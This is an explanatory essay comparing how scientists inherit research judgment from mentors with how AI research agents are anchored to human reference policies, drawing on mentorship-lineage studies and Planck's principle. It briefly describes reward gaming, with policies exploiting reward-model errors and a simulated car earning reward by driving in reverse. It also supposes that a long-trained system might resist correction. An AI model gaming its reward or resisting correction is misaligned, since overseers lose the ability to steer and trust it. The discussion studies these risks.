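# Mentorship, Planck's principle and how strongly to anchor AI research judgment to human experts

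## What is being compared when AI research judgment is likened to a scientist's training?

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before doing the work. Young scientists usually borrow it at first from a mentor, who supervises their doctoral or postdoctoral research, and revise it as their own projects succeed or fail. Developers who want an AI system to choose research directions must similarly decide how much its judgment should follow human experts and how much it should follow results. Economists and sociologists of science have measured parts of the human process, which gives some basis for comparison.

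Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, a test of six AI models as research agents, notes that AI agents can already search the literature, run experiments and write reports. Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied on agents to set research agendas.

A decision made in Toronto in 2011 illustrates research judgment. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, had written software for training neural networks on graphics processors and had used it on CIFAR-10, a small collection of images. He could sensibly have kept improving results on small collections, where a neural network from a Swiss lab had just won four image-recognition contests, or he could try ImageNet, a far larger collection on which the method might not work. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a fellow student,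 Ilya Sutskever, talked Krizhevsky into the ImageNet project, with Geoffrey Hinton as principal investigator. The resulting network, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and computer vision researchers switched to neural networks. Research judgment is whatever let Sutskever prefer ImageNet before anyone had run the experiment that makes the choice look obvious now, though a single success can't rule out luck.

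Some definitions of research judgment cover only the choice of problem. AI researcher Chris Olah uses roughly this definition in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Other definitions also include the smaller decisions within a project. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "decision fork" for a point where several directions are open, one leads to a better outcome, and the person or system choosing can't yet see which. Its example is the choice between clean and hasty software. Both versions pass the same tests on the day they are written, and the clean one's advantage appears only later, when every further change is easier.

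### Learning from experts and learning from results

One way to acquire research judgment is imitation, which means learning to pick the projects that good researchers pick. The other is learning from outcome feedback, which is evidence of how research turned out, such as a proof, a replication, a working method or later citations.

Properly testing one research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. Olah suggests that students get faster feedback by listing ideas and asking a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. But a student who learns this way also learns the mentor's mistakes. Olah thinks a researcher's taste probably owes a great deal to advisers and collaborators, and tells readers to ask where their community's taste has recently been wrong. In a reply reproduced in *Research Taste Exercises*, Christian Szegedy went further and blamed most of his own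 research errors on listening to respected mentors. Olah saw truth in that but warned of survivorship bias, because students who ignored good advice and got nowhere are less likely to be giving advice themselves.

Results could in principle correct a mentor's mistakes, but they are few, come late, and cover only the projects that somebody chose to run. If Krizhevsky had stayed with small images, nobody in that lab would have learned what they had missed. Kanke avoided this problem on a small scale. The six models proposed 415 small experiments from seven recent papers and ranked them, and a separate AI system then attempted every one, including the lowest ranked, which produced a kind of record that scientists never get of their own careers.

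A good result doesn't prove a good decision either, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the outcome also depends on circumstances and on how well someone carried out the work. They therefore compared several attempts by AI agents at the same task that shared the same history up to a fork and then diverged, so that the difference in results came mainly from the choice. Only 10.8% of their 4,657 candidate forks passed checks for guessable answers and unclear verdicts. Some of what a researcher needs to know isn't available at the time of choosing. When Pan and colleagues asked 14 AI models to choose at the remaining forks, average accuracy was 62.3% where a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% where only substantial later work could settle the matter. Random guessing would score 25%. They also varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, and more of it made no real difference.

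Whether a result counts as a success can also depend on the threshold chosen for it. In Kanke's experiments, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, that a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the proposals required a difference of at least 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required at least 8 and failed. A learner given only "pass" or "fail" would have drawn opposite lessons from much the same evidence.

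Training on citations mixes imitation with learning from outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge research and treats citations as the community's verdict on a paper's impact. But a citation also records another researcher's choice to build on the work, so a model rewarded with citations is partly imitating the community indirectly. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI agents anticipate the research that people go on to do, explicitly warns that closely matching human choices does not by itself imply better research. A proof or a replication is stronger evidence in this respect because it depends less on what is popular.

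### What it means to anchor a system to human judgment

An AI system that learns from results usually does so by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the usual precaution for language models, which is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour moves away from a reference version, often the one trained earlier on human examples. Without this penalty, a system whose reward comes from a model of human preferences may exploit that model's errors.

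*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), on a board game of alliances and betrayals, uses the term "anchor policy" for such a reference. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and this one was learned by imitating human players. The agent sought reward but was penalized for departing from the anchor policy. A heavy penalty made it play much as the humans had, and lowering the penalty let it depart from human play when that earned more reward.

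Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give a plainer example from driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first fitted a policy to 30 minutes of recorded human driving and froze it. They then trained a second policy in simulation, among copies of itself. They rewarded it for reaching its destination and penalized it for crashing, leaving the road, or making different choices from the frozen policy. Without that last penalty, a car could earn the reward by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as it arrived safely. Among replayed human traffic, the policy trained with that penalty caused collisions in 0.7% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the one trained without it and 1.6% for a system trained to imitate 52 days of human driving.

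The quality of the anchor mattered too. When Cornelisse and colleagues anchored the policy to only ten minutes of human driving, it still caused fewer collisions than the unanchored one but was involved in more overall (3.9% against 2.7%).

Developers thus have at least two reasons for an anchor. The reward may be wrong, or it may be right but allow many solutions that people can't work with. Both problems could arise in research. A system rewarded for citations might learn to chase fashionable topics, and one rewarded for correct results might pursue a programme that no human could follow or use.

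An anchor in research judgment is a starting judgment that a learner takes from others and that continues to pull on the learner as it gathers its own results. The starting point and the pull can occur separately. The second driving policy began from scratch and was subject only to the pull, whereas a language model usually begins as a copy of its reference. Anchor strength is the amount of contrary evidence needed to move the learner a given distance, and statistical theory can provide a formula for it.

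### Mentorship lineages

If scientists begin with their mentors' judgment, their choices should partly reflect who trained them. Several large databases record mentorship lineages, which are chains of mentors and mentees across generations.

Neurotree, the best-known academic genealogy in the life sciences, began with a conversation about two papers with conflicting ideas about circuits in the visual cortex. Stephen David, then a graduate student, was discussing them with his adviser, Jack Gallant, who remarked that each group of authors could trace its training to a different lab. *Tracing neuroscience's family tree to track its growth* (David, 2025) describes how David and his labmate Ben Hayden then built a database of the field's mentors and trainees. It started with about 500 neuroscientists and now covers 150,000. It also grew into The Academic Family Tree, which spans more than 50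 fields and lists about 835,200 people and 801,900 connections between them. Mathematicians have the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which had 321,553 records in March 2025. Its founder, Harry Coonce, originally thought 10,000 would be great.

Measuring what a mentor passes on requires more than a record of who mentored whom. *A dataset of mentorship in bioscience with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2022) links 743,176 mentorship relationships from the Academic Family Tree to the scientists' publications and to numerical summaries of their content. Researchers can use these to measure how close a mentee's topics are to the mentor's.

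Volunteers supply most of the Academic Family Tree's entries, and the record is incomplete. Nearly every modern scientist had at least one mentor, so a complete tree would have at least about as many connections as people, but this one has fewer. A connection also shows only that one person trained with another. The student may have absorbed the mentor's view of the field, rejected it, or learned only a laboratory technique.

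### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography* that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and a generation grows up that is familiar with it. People now call this Planck's principle and often shorten it to the claim that science advances one funeral at a time.

Planck had in mind his dispute with the energetics school, which treated heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one as analogous to a weight falling to the ground. He held that the two are fundamentally different because nothing can completely undo the flow of heat. He recalled that his arguments got nowhere against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. His view eventually won through Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory rather than through Planck's arguments.

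The episode fits Planck's famous sentence rather badly. His complaint was about authority, and age had little to do with it. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and Boltzmann, on the winning side, was older than Ostwald. Planck also changed his own mind in mid-career. He had been indifferent and even somewhat hostile to the atomic theory, but in 1900, at 42, he took up Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to explain his own radiation law.

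Later writers have put at least three different claims under Planck's name:

- **The age claim:** individual scientists become more resistant to new ideas as they grow older.
- **The eminence claim:** leading scientists hold a field in place, whatever their age. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) puts forward a version of this, in which the position and influence of established figures often matter more than age alone.
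- **The replacement claim:** fields change because new people arrive, while the people already there keep their views. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reads Planck this way.

Any of these can be true without the others. Scientists might fix their views at 30, so that a researcher of 65 is no more stubborn than one of 40, and replacement would still drive change. An eminent scientist might be open to persuasion and still keep a field from changing, because outsiders expect resistance and work on something else. Or older scientists might resist a new idea but have too little influence for their resistance to matter.

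The claims also need different evidence. The age claim can be tested by comparing how quickly older and younger scientists accept the same idea, the eminence claim by examining what happens to a field when it loses a leading figure, and the replacement claim by counting how many of an idea's supporters are converts and how many are newcomers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) present their study of the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists as a test of Planck's principle, though it bears mainly on the eminence claim. On age, they note little empirical support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept paradigm-shifting ideas.

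### The comparison, part by part

Likening an AI system's training to a scientist's career involves four separate correspondences.

| In a scientist's career | In an AI system's training |
|---|---|
| The mentor's judgment of what is worth doing | The anchor, built from human experts' choices or ratings |
| The results of the scientist's own projects | Outcome feedback, which sets the reward |
| Career stage, from student to senior researcher | Training stage, from imitating experts to learning from results |
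| Turnover, as a new generation takes over | Retraining, as developers replace one model with another |

This is an analogy, so a finding about scientists does not yet establish anything about AI systems. The analogy's weak points need testing once the human evidence is in, but some are already visible. Developers set the penalty that keeps a system close to its anchor and can change it at will. Nobody sets a mentor's influence that way, and it may outlast the supervision if reviewers and hiring committees share the mentor's views. An AI system can also get far more feedback than a scientist, at least where experiments are small. Each of the 415 experiments in Kanke's study had a limit of 45 minutes on a single processor.

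Career stage is perhaps the loosest match. As scientists age, they gain experience, but usually also status, a reputation to defend and years of investment in particular methods. A system that has trained for longer has more experience but need not have any of these other things. Retraining also differs from generational turnover, because developers can either start again with a new model or continue from the old one, and even a new model may learn from text that its predecessors wrote.

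Planck's three claims therefore raise different worries about AI. If the age claim carried over, long training on expert choices might make a system hard to correct when results contradicted those choices. The eminence claim would matter most if many researchers came to rely on the same system's judgment, because its preferences could then discourage other lines of research even if the system were easy to correct. If the replacement claim held for machines, correcting an existing model might achieve less than training a new one.

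## What do scientists take over from their mentors?

The simplest inheritance to look for is whether people trained by prolific mentors go on to train many students themselves, since a mentorship database alone can measure it. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) looked for this among 7,259 mathematicians in the Mathematics Genealogy Project who graduated between 1900 and 1960, the years with the most reliable records. They called the number of students each mathematician trained "fecundity". Fecundity doesn't show what anyone worked on, but it is correlated with success. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained many more students than other mathematicians, and people who published more also tended to train more.

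Testing for inheritance first requires an estimate of how many students mathematicians would train if their mentors had no influence on that number. A simple model fits the observed numbers well. Each mathematician belongs to one of two groups and, after each student, either takes on another with a probability fixed for that group or stops. The fitted values imply a probability of about 90% in one group and 12% in the other. The share of mathematicians in the first group changed a good deal with wars and research funding, but the two probabilities stayed about the same for 60 years.

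In that process, the number of students a mathematician trains is unrelated to the number their mentor trained. To test this, Malmgren and colleagues built 1,000 artificial genealogies by repeatedly swapping mentors between students who had graduated in the same year. The swaps changed who mentored whom, but not how many students each person had. In a stricter version, the two mentors also had to have graduated in the same year as each other.

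Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected from the artificial pairings. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more people than expected, while students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Simple copying can't explain this, because it would have led students of the least prolific mentors to train fewer people than expected. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that a mentor with one or two students may give each more attention, while a prolific mentor may have less and less time for each. They also offer explanations that don't require mentors to teach anything about mentoring. For example, students who hope to train many people might seek out prolific mentors early in those mentors' careers, while students without that ambition might come later.

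### A habit of changing fields

*The Longevity of Innovation* comes closer to research judgment, because it measures how readily scientists take up new fields. It fits a curve, F ~ N^β, to each career, where N is the number of papers so far and F is the number of fields they cover. The exponent β describes how fast new fields appear as papers accumulate. A simple count of fields would be misleading, because anyone who publishes for longer will cover more fields.

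Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, which means the number of fields his papers covered grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23, which means growth of about 17% per doubling. The study calls scientists with a high β generalists and those with a low β specialists.

It then compares 87,840 scientists in the Academic Family Tree with their main advisers. Generalists tended to have had generalist advisers, and specialists tended to have had specialist ones. The resemblance was weaker for an adviser's later students and for pairs further apart in career age, although both slopes are small. The study explains this by suggesting that a mentor's influence fades late in the mentor's career, which would fit what Malmgren and colleagues found among the last students of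 prolific mathematicians. But advisers and students far apart in career age also trained in different periods, when employers and journals may have expected different degrees of specialization.

Citations also give some evidence of what scientists keep from their training. The study identified the reference that each of 2.7 million scientists had cited most often and compared its date with that of the scientist's first paper. Scientists generally stayed attached to work they had encountered early in their careers. Generalists were less attached to such work than specialists and relied more on newer work. The proposed reason is that each move into an unfamiliar field makes a scientist a newcomer again and weakens old commitments.

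This is partly because a scientist who stays in one field for forty years simply has far more chances to cite its classics than one who leaves. Weak attachment to their training could also cause some scientists to leave, rather than result from leaving.

If advisers do pass on the habit of changing fields, it may affect their students' work. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, generalists were more likely than specialists at every career stage to write papers in the top 5% on the disruption index. This disputed citation measure is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on. The likelihood of writing such papers fell with career age in every group, but late-career generalists were still about as likely to write them as early-career specialists. Generalists published considerably fewer papers a year.

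The study attributes the generalists' advantage to how they learn and choose collaborators. Knowing about more fields doesn't seem to explain it. Papers that cited work from more fields were less likely to be disruptive, and all-generalist teams did better than all-specialist teams whose references covered the same number of fields.

Generalists nevertheless became rarer in all ten disciplines examined between 1900 and 2020, especially in the natural sciences. The study treats this as consistent with mentors reproducing their own style, but the proportions would not change if generalists trained generalists and specialists trained specialists at equal rates. A likelier cause is that hiring, promotion and funding largely reward specialization, which the study also notes.

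### Influence or selection?

Scientists may resemble their mentors because they chose mentors who were already like them. A student who enjoys moving between fields might well avoid an adviser who has spent thirty years on one. *The Longevity of Innovation* gives some reason to suspect this, because it finds that scientists also resemble their collaborators in β, and collaborators often have not trained each other.

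Selection can sometimes explain all of an apparent effect of mentoring. In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder studied economics graduate students at three Dutch universities and found that the supervisor's research record helped predict who finished and who dropped out. But supervisors with good records seemed to attract and select better students. Van Ours and Ridder found no evidence that having an active researcher as supervisor made any difference beyond that.

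The cleanest way to separate the two explanations is to assign mentors at random. *Social Influence in Career Choice*, by Eesley and Wang, randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class either a mentor who was an entrepreneur or one who wasn't. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents had not been entrepreneurs. Mentors can therefore change what people decide to do, even when neither side chose the other. But deciding to join a young company is very different from deciding which scientific problem to work on, and students in a class have a different relationship with a mentor than doctoral students have with a supervisor.

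Scientists are rarely matched with advisers at random, but they don't deliberately choose all of an adviser's traits either. A young biologist might join a lab for its work on a particular protein and only later discover that the head of the lab likes to patent things. The biologist is then exposed to an attitude that played no part in the choice. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) builds on this point to examine whether biomedical scientists who patented made their advisees more likely to patent.

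One of their methods gives more weight to unlikely pairings. It uses what is known about each young scientist to estimate their chance of getting a patenting adviser. If people with a certain background had a one-in-five chance, each of them who got such an adviser would count five times in the analysis, and each who didn't would count 1.25 times. After this weighting, scientists with and without patenting advisers should look alike in everything the researchers measured. They could still differ in something unmeasured, such as a private interest in business.

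Their other method, instrumental variables, compares people according to a circumstance that affects which adviser they get. This gets around the unmeasured interest, but the estimate is wrong if the circumstance affects their later patenting in any way other than through the adviser. Liu and colleagues also drew on qualitative evidence, and they concluded that young scientists do adopt their advisers' orientation towards commercial science. Because the two statistical methods can fail for different reasons, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

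*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies students who lost their professors for reasons unrelated to the students' abilities. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. Universities dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. The 41 were younger than their colleagues, on average, and accounted for nearly half of the citations to all 224 professors' recent papers.

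Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin five of its 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. Universities often took years to fill the vacancies, partly because the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension. Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated immediately, so they could hardly keep supervising their students unofficially.

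Waldinger followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. The study measured a department's quality by the citations to its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932, and used only the changes in quality that the dismissals caused. It compared each department with its own past, so Göttingen's long-standing advantages could not explain the result. It also compared students who graduated in the same year, which removed the effect of any policy that affected all universities equally.

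The dismissals did not always reduce average faculty quality. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematics professors, and its average rose because those three had been cited less than the rest. Such variation helped Waldinger estimate the effect of faculty quality separately from the effect of having fewer professors per student.

Waldinger estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal (the sample average was 24%) and 10 points more likely to become a full professor (the average was 19%). It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11. Excluding Jewish students, who faced persecution of their own, did not change the findings.

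This is strong evidence that training matters beyond the selection of good students, but much weaker evidence about what the students learned. A leading mathematician might have taught them which problems were worth attempting, or might just have taught them more mathematics and written letters that got them jobs. The main measure also describes a whole department, not a student's own supervisor. However, Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports Waldinger's finding that the dismissals did most harm to students whose own supervisors were highly cited. The damage is therefore less likely to have come only from the upheaval of losing a supervisor, since losing an obscure one would have been an upheaval too.

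In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to test whether good colleagues also made the remaining professors more productive. The quality of their local department made no difference, but the quality of their co-authors did. The likely reason is that professors, unlike students, already had professional networks beyond their own university. Scientists seem to learn from local colleagues mostly while they are young.

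The Dutch and German results could both be right, because the studies measured different outcomes. Van Ours and Ridder looked at whether students finished, while Waldinger looked at what graduates later published and which posts they reached. A distinguished supervisor might greatly improve a thesis without making the student much more likely to finish it.

### Judgment that is hard to put into words

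These studies show that mentors can change careers, but they don't show a mentor teaching anyone to judge a research idea. That would be difficult to observe, because scientists who judge well often can't explain how they do it. Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste* (2012) describes the view of William Beveridge, who wrote about the practice of research, that taste is partly inborn and partly a product of training. A scientist with no definite hypothesis may prefer one line of work because of vague hints that it leads towards important questions. Beveridge compared this to writing, where people usually judge a sentence by feel and only occasionally check its grammar.

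Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such abilities tacit knowledge and discussed them at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He argued that if a skill cannot be fully specified, nobody can pass it on by giving instructions. An apprentice has to watch and imitate a master, trusting the example before understanding why it works. The apprentice can then pick up rules that the master has never consciously formulated. Such a skill can disappear if a single generation stops practising it, because no written account is complete enough to restore it.

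If Polanyi was right, a student can't easily adopt only the good parts of a mentor's judgment. A student who doesn't yet know why the mentor rejects certain problems can't tell whether the reason is sound or a prejudice.

The best-known testimony about such apprenticeships comes from Nobel laureates in *Scientific Elite*, by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. She traced the careers of the American laureates who won prizes between 1907 and 1972 and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. More than half of the laureates had worked under an older laureate. In describing what they had gained, they emphasized specific knowledge less than standards of work and ways of thinking, including a sense of which problems were important and what made a solution elegant.

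These are successful people's recollections, and Zuckerman had no equally detailed interviews with the same masters' apprentices who never won a prize. Selection is also a serious possibility, since famous scientists can choose among very able applicants. Zuckerman also found that advantages accumulated over the laureates' careers, so a place in a famous lab may have led to other opportunities regardless of what they learned there. A commenter on *teaching the unteachable*, a LessWrong post about skills that are hard to teach, pointed out that physics prizes rarely go to the more theoretical work on less established subjects, and that students usually work in their teacher's field. A student could then inherit better odds of a prize along with the field. The interviews are still useful as a description of what apprentices thought they were learning, but they can't show how much it contributed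 to the prizes.

Some knowledge that looks tacit may be teachable. Physics Today's *how to become a successful physicist* describes research that breaks problem-solving in physics into a set of decisions. Students can practise these decisions on increasingly complicated tasks with regular feedback, much as apprentices learn a building trade. This suggests that students don't have to pick up everything by spending time around an expert. It doesn't refute Polanyi, though, because the feedback still has to come from someone who can recognize a good decision.

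Trainees can practise predicting their mentor's judgment in a similar way. Before asking the mentor which of two experiments to run, a student writes down which one the mentor will probably prefer, and why. If the prediction is wrong, the student asks what the mentor noticed and restates the reasoning until the mentor agrees with the restatement. The mentor might have seen that one experiment would be hard to interpret whatever its result. Knowing this reason is more useful than knowing only which experiment the mentor prefers, because the student can apply it to later experiments that the two never discuss.

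Learning from a mentor's verdicts in this way is safest for small decisions. If the mentor prefers one way of running an experiment, the student may be able to find out in a few days whether that was good advice. When choosing a problem to spend three years on, the student relies more on the mentor and has much less chance of checking the advice before acting on it.

Disagreement is useful for the same reason. In the rating exercise in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, the student goes back to the mentor to discuss the ratings that the student still disputes after some thought. Olah also recommends interviewing other researchers about how they pick problems, and trying to state the strongest case for a neighbouring research school with different taste. Both give the student something to compare the mentor's judgment with.

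Sergey Gorbunov takes a stronger position in the same collection, advising graduate students not to listen to advisers or established researchers, who have their own agendas. Gorbunov concedes, with some humour, that students could use this advice as a reason to reject it.

### Topics and standards

A student can copy a mentor's topics or the mentor's standards for which questions are worth asking and which answers are good enough. For example, a biologist might study sleep in fruit flies and never build on an effect until two different methods have shown it. One student might go on to study sleep in fruit flies but rely on single experiments, while another moves to plant roots and always requires two methods. Comparing the subjects of their papers would make the first student seem closer to the mentor, although the second has taken over more of the mentor's judgment.

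This limits what measurements of mentoring can show. The text comparisons that Ke and colleagues made possible are good at detecting shared topics. Patenting is closer to a standard because it partly reflects a view of what research is for, although an advisee may also have learned how to file a patent. The exponent β describes a habit of staying with a topic or moving to others. A student who acquired a generalist adviser's habit would probably end up working on subjects the adviser never studied, and the distance between their topics would then be a result of the adviser's influence.

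Students often have to learn standards by working on their mentor's topics, because mentors judge most reliably on problems they know well and newcomers have few problems of their own to bring. Olah describes doctoral students whose interests differ from their adviser's and who bend their ideas into something the adviser will accept. The resulting projects are compromises, and the students get little practice in judging what is good. Olah suggests moving to a group with matching interests, or adopting the present group's interests for a while and trying to exercise good taste within them. Students who take the second option can later leave the topics and keep the judgment they developed.

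Students who drop their mentor's topics but keep the standards can still go wrong, because a poor standard is harder to detect than a poor topic. Students usually recognize a poor topic eventually, when their experiments keep failing or nobody can use the results. But their standards determine what they count as a failure. Someone who learned to accept very small samples will see many apparent successes and have little reason to doubt their training. Mentors may therefore help students more by teaching them to question the standards they learn than by only passing on good ones.

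Students can also apply the standards they learned from a mentor to very different work, so they can benefit from the mentor without staying in the mentor's research area. The most successful mentees may be the ones who do this, since *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) found that mentees did best when they broke away from their mentors' research topics.

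## How do trainees become independent, and how far from the mentor do the most successful go?

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) compared similar mentors to separate a mentor's influence from the selection of able students. They used records of 37,157 mentors and mentees in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never won one but were similar on 11 attributes, including field, citations, publications, number of students and university rank. Attributes that change over time, such as citations, were matched year by year until the prize, so a student who knew only the 11 attributes could not have picked out the future winner.

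The students of the two kinds of mentor looked comparable at the start. They took first jobs at universities of each rank in nearly identical proportions, and a sample with IQ data from Mensa showed no significant difference. Students of future prizewinners were later 5.2 times as likely as the others to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for the students' citations, co-authors and several other factors, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. They describe the advantage in their abstract as two- to fourfold.

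In Chemistry World, Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems using very large datasets, praised these controls and concluded that hidden know-how passes from mentor to protégé. Another possibility is that specialists and well-informed students know whose work matters long before a prize committee does. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analyzing students who graduated at least ten years before the prize. The unadjusted ratios for this group were much the same, at 5.7 and 4.3.

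The advantage took about ten years after graduation to appear. Until then, students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. Uzzi suggests in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while other scientists take longer to see the value of more controversial work.

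However, very few scientists who start as low performers finish at the top. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) reports this result from a study of 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. It is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding, because the students of future prizewinners trailed a strong comparison group and were hardly low performers.

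### Different topics and few joint papers

Mentees were more likely to receive high honours if their topics differed from the mentor's, and less likely if they had written a large share of their papers with the mentor. In one of the fitted models for prizes, ten extra percentage points of joint papers went with about 24% lower odds of winning. (The article's text gives a smaller effect, which works out at about 14%.)

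Mentors may not expect this. In an older study cited by Ma and colleagues, 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly chose people whose careers closely resembled their own.

Ma and colleagues think the valuable part of the training is tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question, which a student can use on topics the mentor has never studied. This fits the distinction between a mentor's topics and a mentor's standards. But the evidence that students should leave the mentor's topics is weaker than the evidence about prizewinning mentors. Matching gave the two groups of students comparable mentors, but it didn't make students who left their mentor's topics comparable with those who stayed. Perhaps the most original students left and would have won prizes anyway.

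The regressions also hold the mentee's citation impact constant, so among mentees whose work is cited about equally, those who work on different topics from their mentors are more likely to be honoured. This may be because a prize committee could easily credit the mentor with the main ideas when both work on the same topics. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that joint papers may make the mentee seem less independent.

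Honours are therefore a poor guide to whether research gets better as a mentee moves away from the mentor. Citations are also far from perfect, but they don't depend on a committee deciding who had the idea.

### How to measure a mentee's topics

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, studied more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. For each pair, they built a network of the papers either person had written. They linked two papers if at least one later paper cited both, because papers cited together are usually about related subjects. An algorithm then divided the network into clusters whose papers had more links with one another than expected by chance. Each cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic.

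Xing and colleagues sorted these topics by the mentor's involvement. A mentor's primary topics are those with more than the median share of the mentor's papers, and the rest are secondary. A topic is new if only the mentee has published on it. The new-topic ratio, R, is the fraction of the mentee's topics that are new.

Suppose a chemist has written 120 papers on catalysts, 50 on polymers, 20 on batteries and 10 on sensors, or 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the total. The median share is 17.5%, so catalysts and polymers are primary topics, and batteries and sensors are secondary. A former student has published on catalysts, batteries, solar cells and water purification. The chemist never studied the last two, so two of the student's four topics are new and R = 2/4 = 1/2. R would be 0 for a student who published only on the chemist's topics and 1 for a student who shared none of them.

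R doesn't depend on how much work the student did on each topic. A student with 50 papers on catalysts and ten on solar cells would have the same R if those numbers were swapped. The classification also covers both people's whole careers. If the student introduced the lab to batteries and the chemist later wrote a few papers about them, batteries could count as the chemist's secondary topic even though the idea was the student's.

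### The path through the mentor's topics

Xing and colleagues selected mentees who published their first paper before 1990, so that they could follow people through long careers. They called the 20% with the most citations "elite mentees", counting only citations received within five years of each paper's publication.

Elite mentees were more likely than mentees in general to combine the mentor's topics with new ones. They were less likely to work only on the mentor's topics and slightly less likely to avoid those topics completely. A larger share of elite mentees than of all mentees had an R above any given threshold up to about 0.7 or 0.8. For higher thresholds, a smaller share of elite mentees than of all mentees did.

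Some of this could be because highly cited scientists have usually written many papers, and a scientist with many papers is more likely to have worked on topics of every kind. Xing and colleagues report that their findings held when they controlled for the breadth of topics in each network, which answers at least part of this objection.

They expected mentees to begin with the mentor's primary topics, shift to the secondary ones, and eventually establish topics of their own. The averages fit this path only loosely. Mentees were already well into the mentor's secondary topics in the first ten years of their careers, when they accumulated about as much impact from those as from the primary ones. Between years 10 and 20, the secondary topics came to have much more impact than the primary ones. New topics became important late, as expected. They had the least impact at first and overtook the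 primary topics only after year 20. These are averages of accumulated citations, so they can't show that individual scientists went through the stages in order.

Xing and colleagues looked separately at elite mentees who eventually surpassed their mentors. These mentees did well in the mentor's secondary topics from early on. At first they gained nearly equal impact from the mentor's primary topics and from new ones, but the new topics pulled ahead sooner than they did for other mentees. Very few relied on primary and new topics without also drawing on secondary ones.

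A mentor's secondary topics probably suit a beginner well. The mentor knows enough about them to prevent elementary mistakes, and the lab may already have some of the equipment. The mentor is also less likely to have taken the best problems or to compete with the student for citations.

Mentees also surpass their mentors much more often in the mentor's secondary topics. In chemistry, about 37% of mentees had more impact than their mentor in the secondary topics but not in the primary ones. Only 1% did so in the primary topics alone, and 2% did so in both. But mentors have, by definition, written less on their secondary topics, so a student of equal ability could overtake them more easily there. The percentages partly reflect where mentors put their effort and don't prove that a student does better work on a secondary topic.

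The lab of the anatomist Giuseppe Levi fits the pattern. Levi trained three future Nobel laureates: Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini. Xing and colleagues note that all three built on what they had learned from him but went into different fields and became better known than he was.

### The inverted U

R counts every new topic as equally new, whether it lies next to the mentor's work or in another discipline. For a finer measure of topic divergence, Xing and colleagues counted steps through the network. Two papers are one step apart if some later paper cites both, and two steps apart if they are connected only through a third paper. The distance L between a mentee and a mentor is the average number of steps from each of the mentee's papers to each of the mentor's:

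L = (sum of the steps between every mentee–mentor pair of papers) ÷ (number of mentee's papers × number of mentor's papers)

If each person has written two papers and the four distances are 1, 2, 2 and 3, then L = 8/4 = 2.

Xing and colleagues then fitted a regression that included both L and its square:

impact = a + b₁L + b₂L² + other factors

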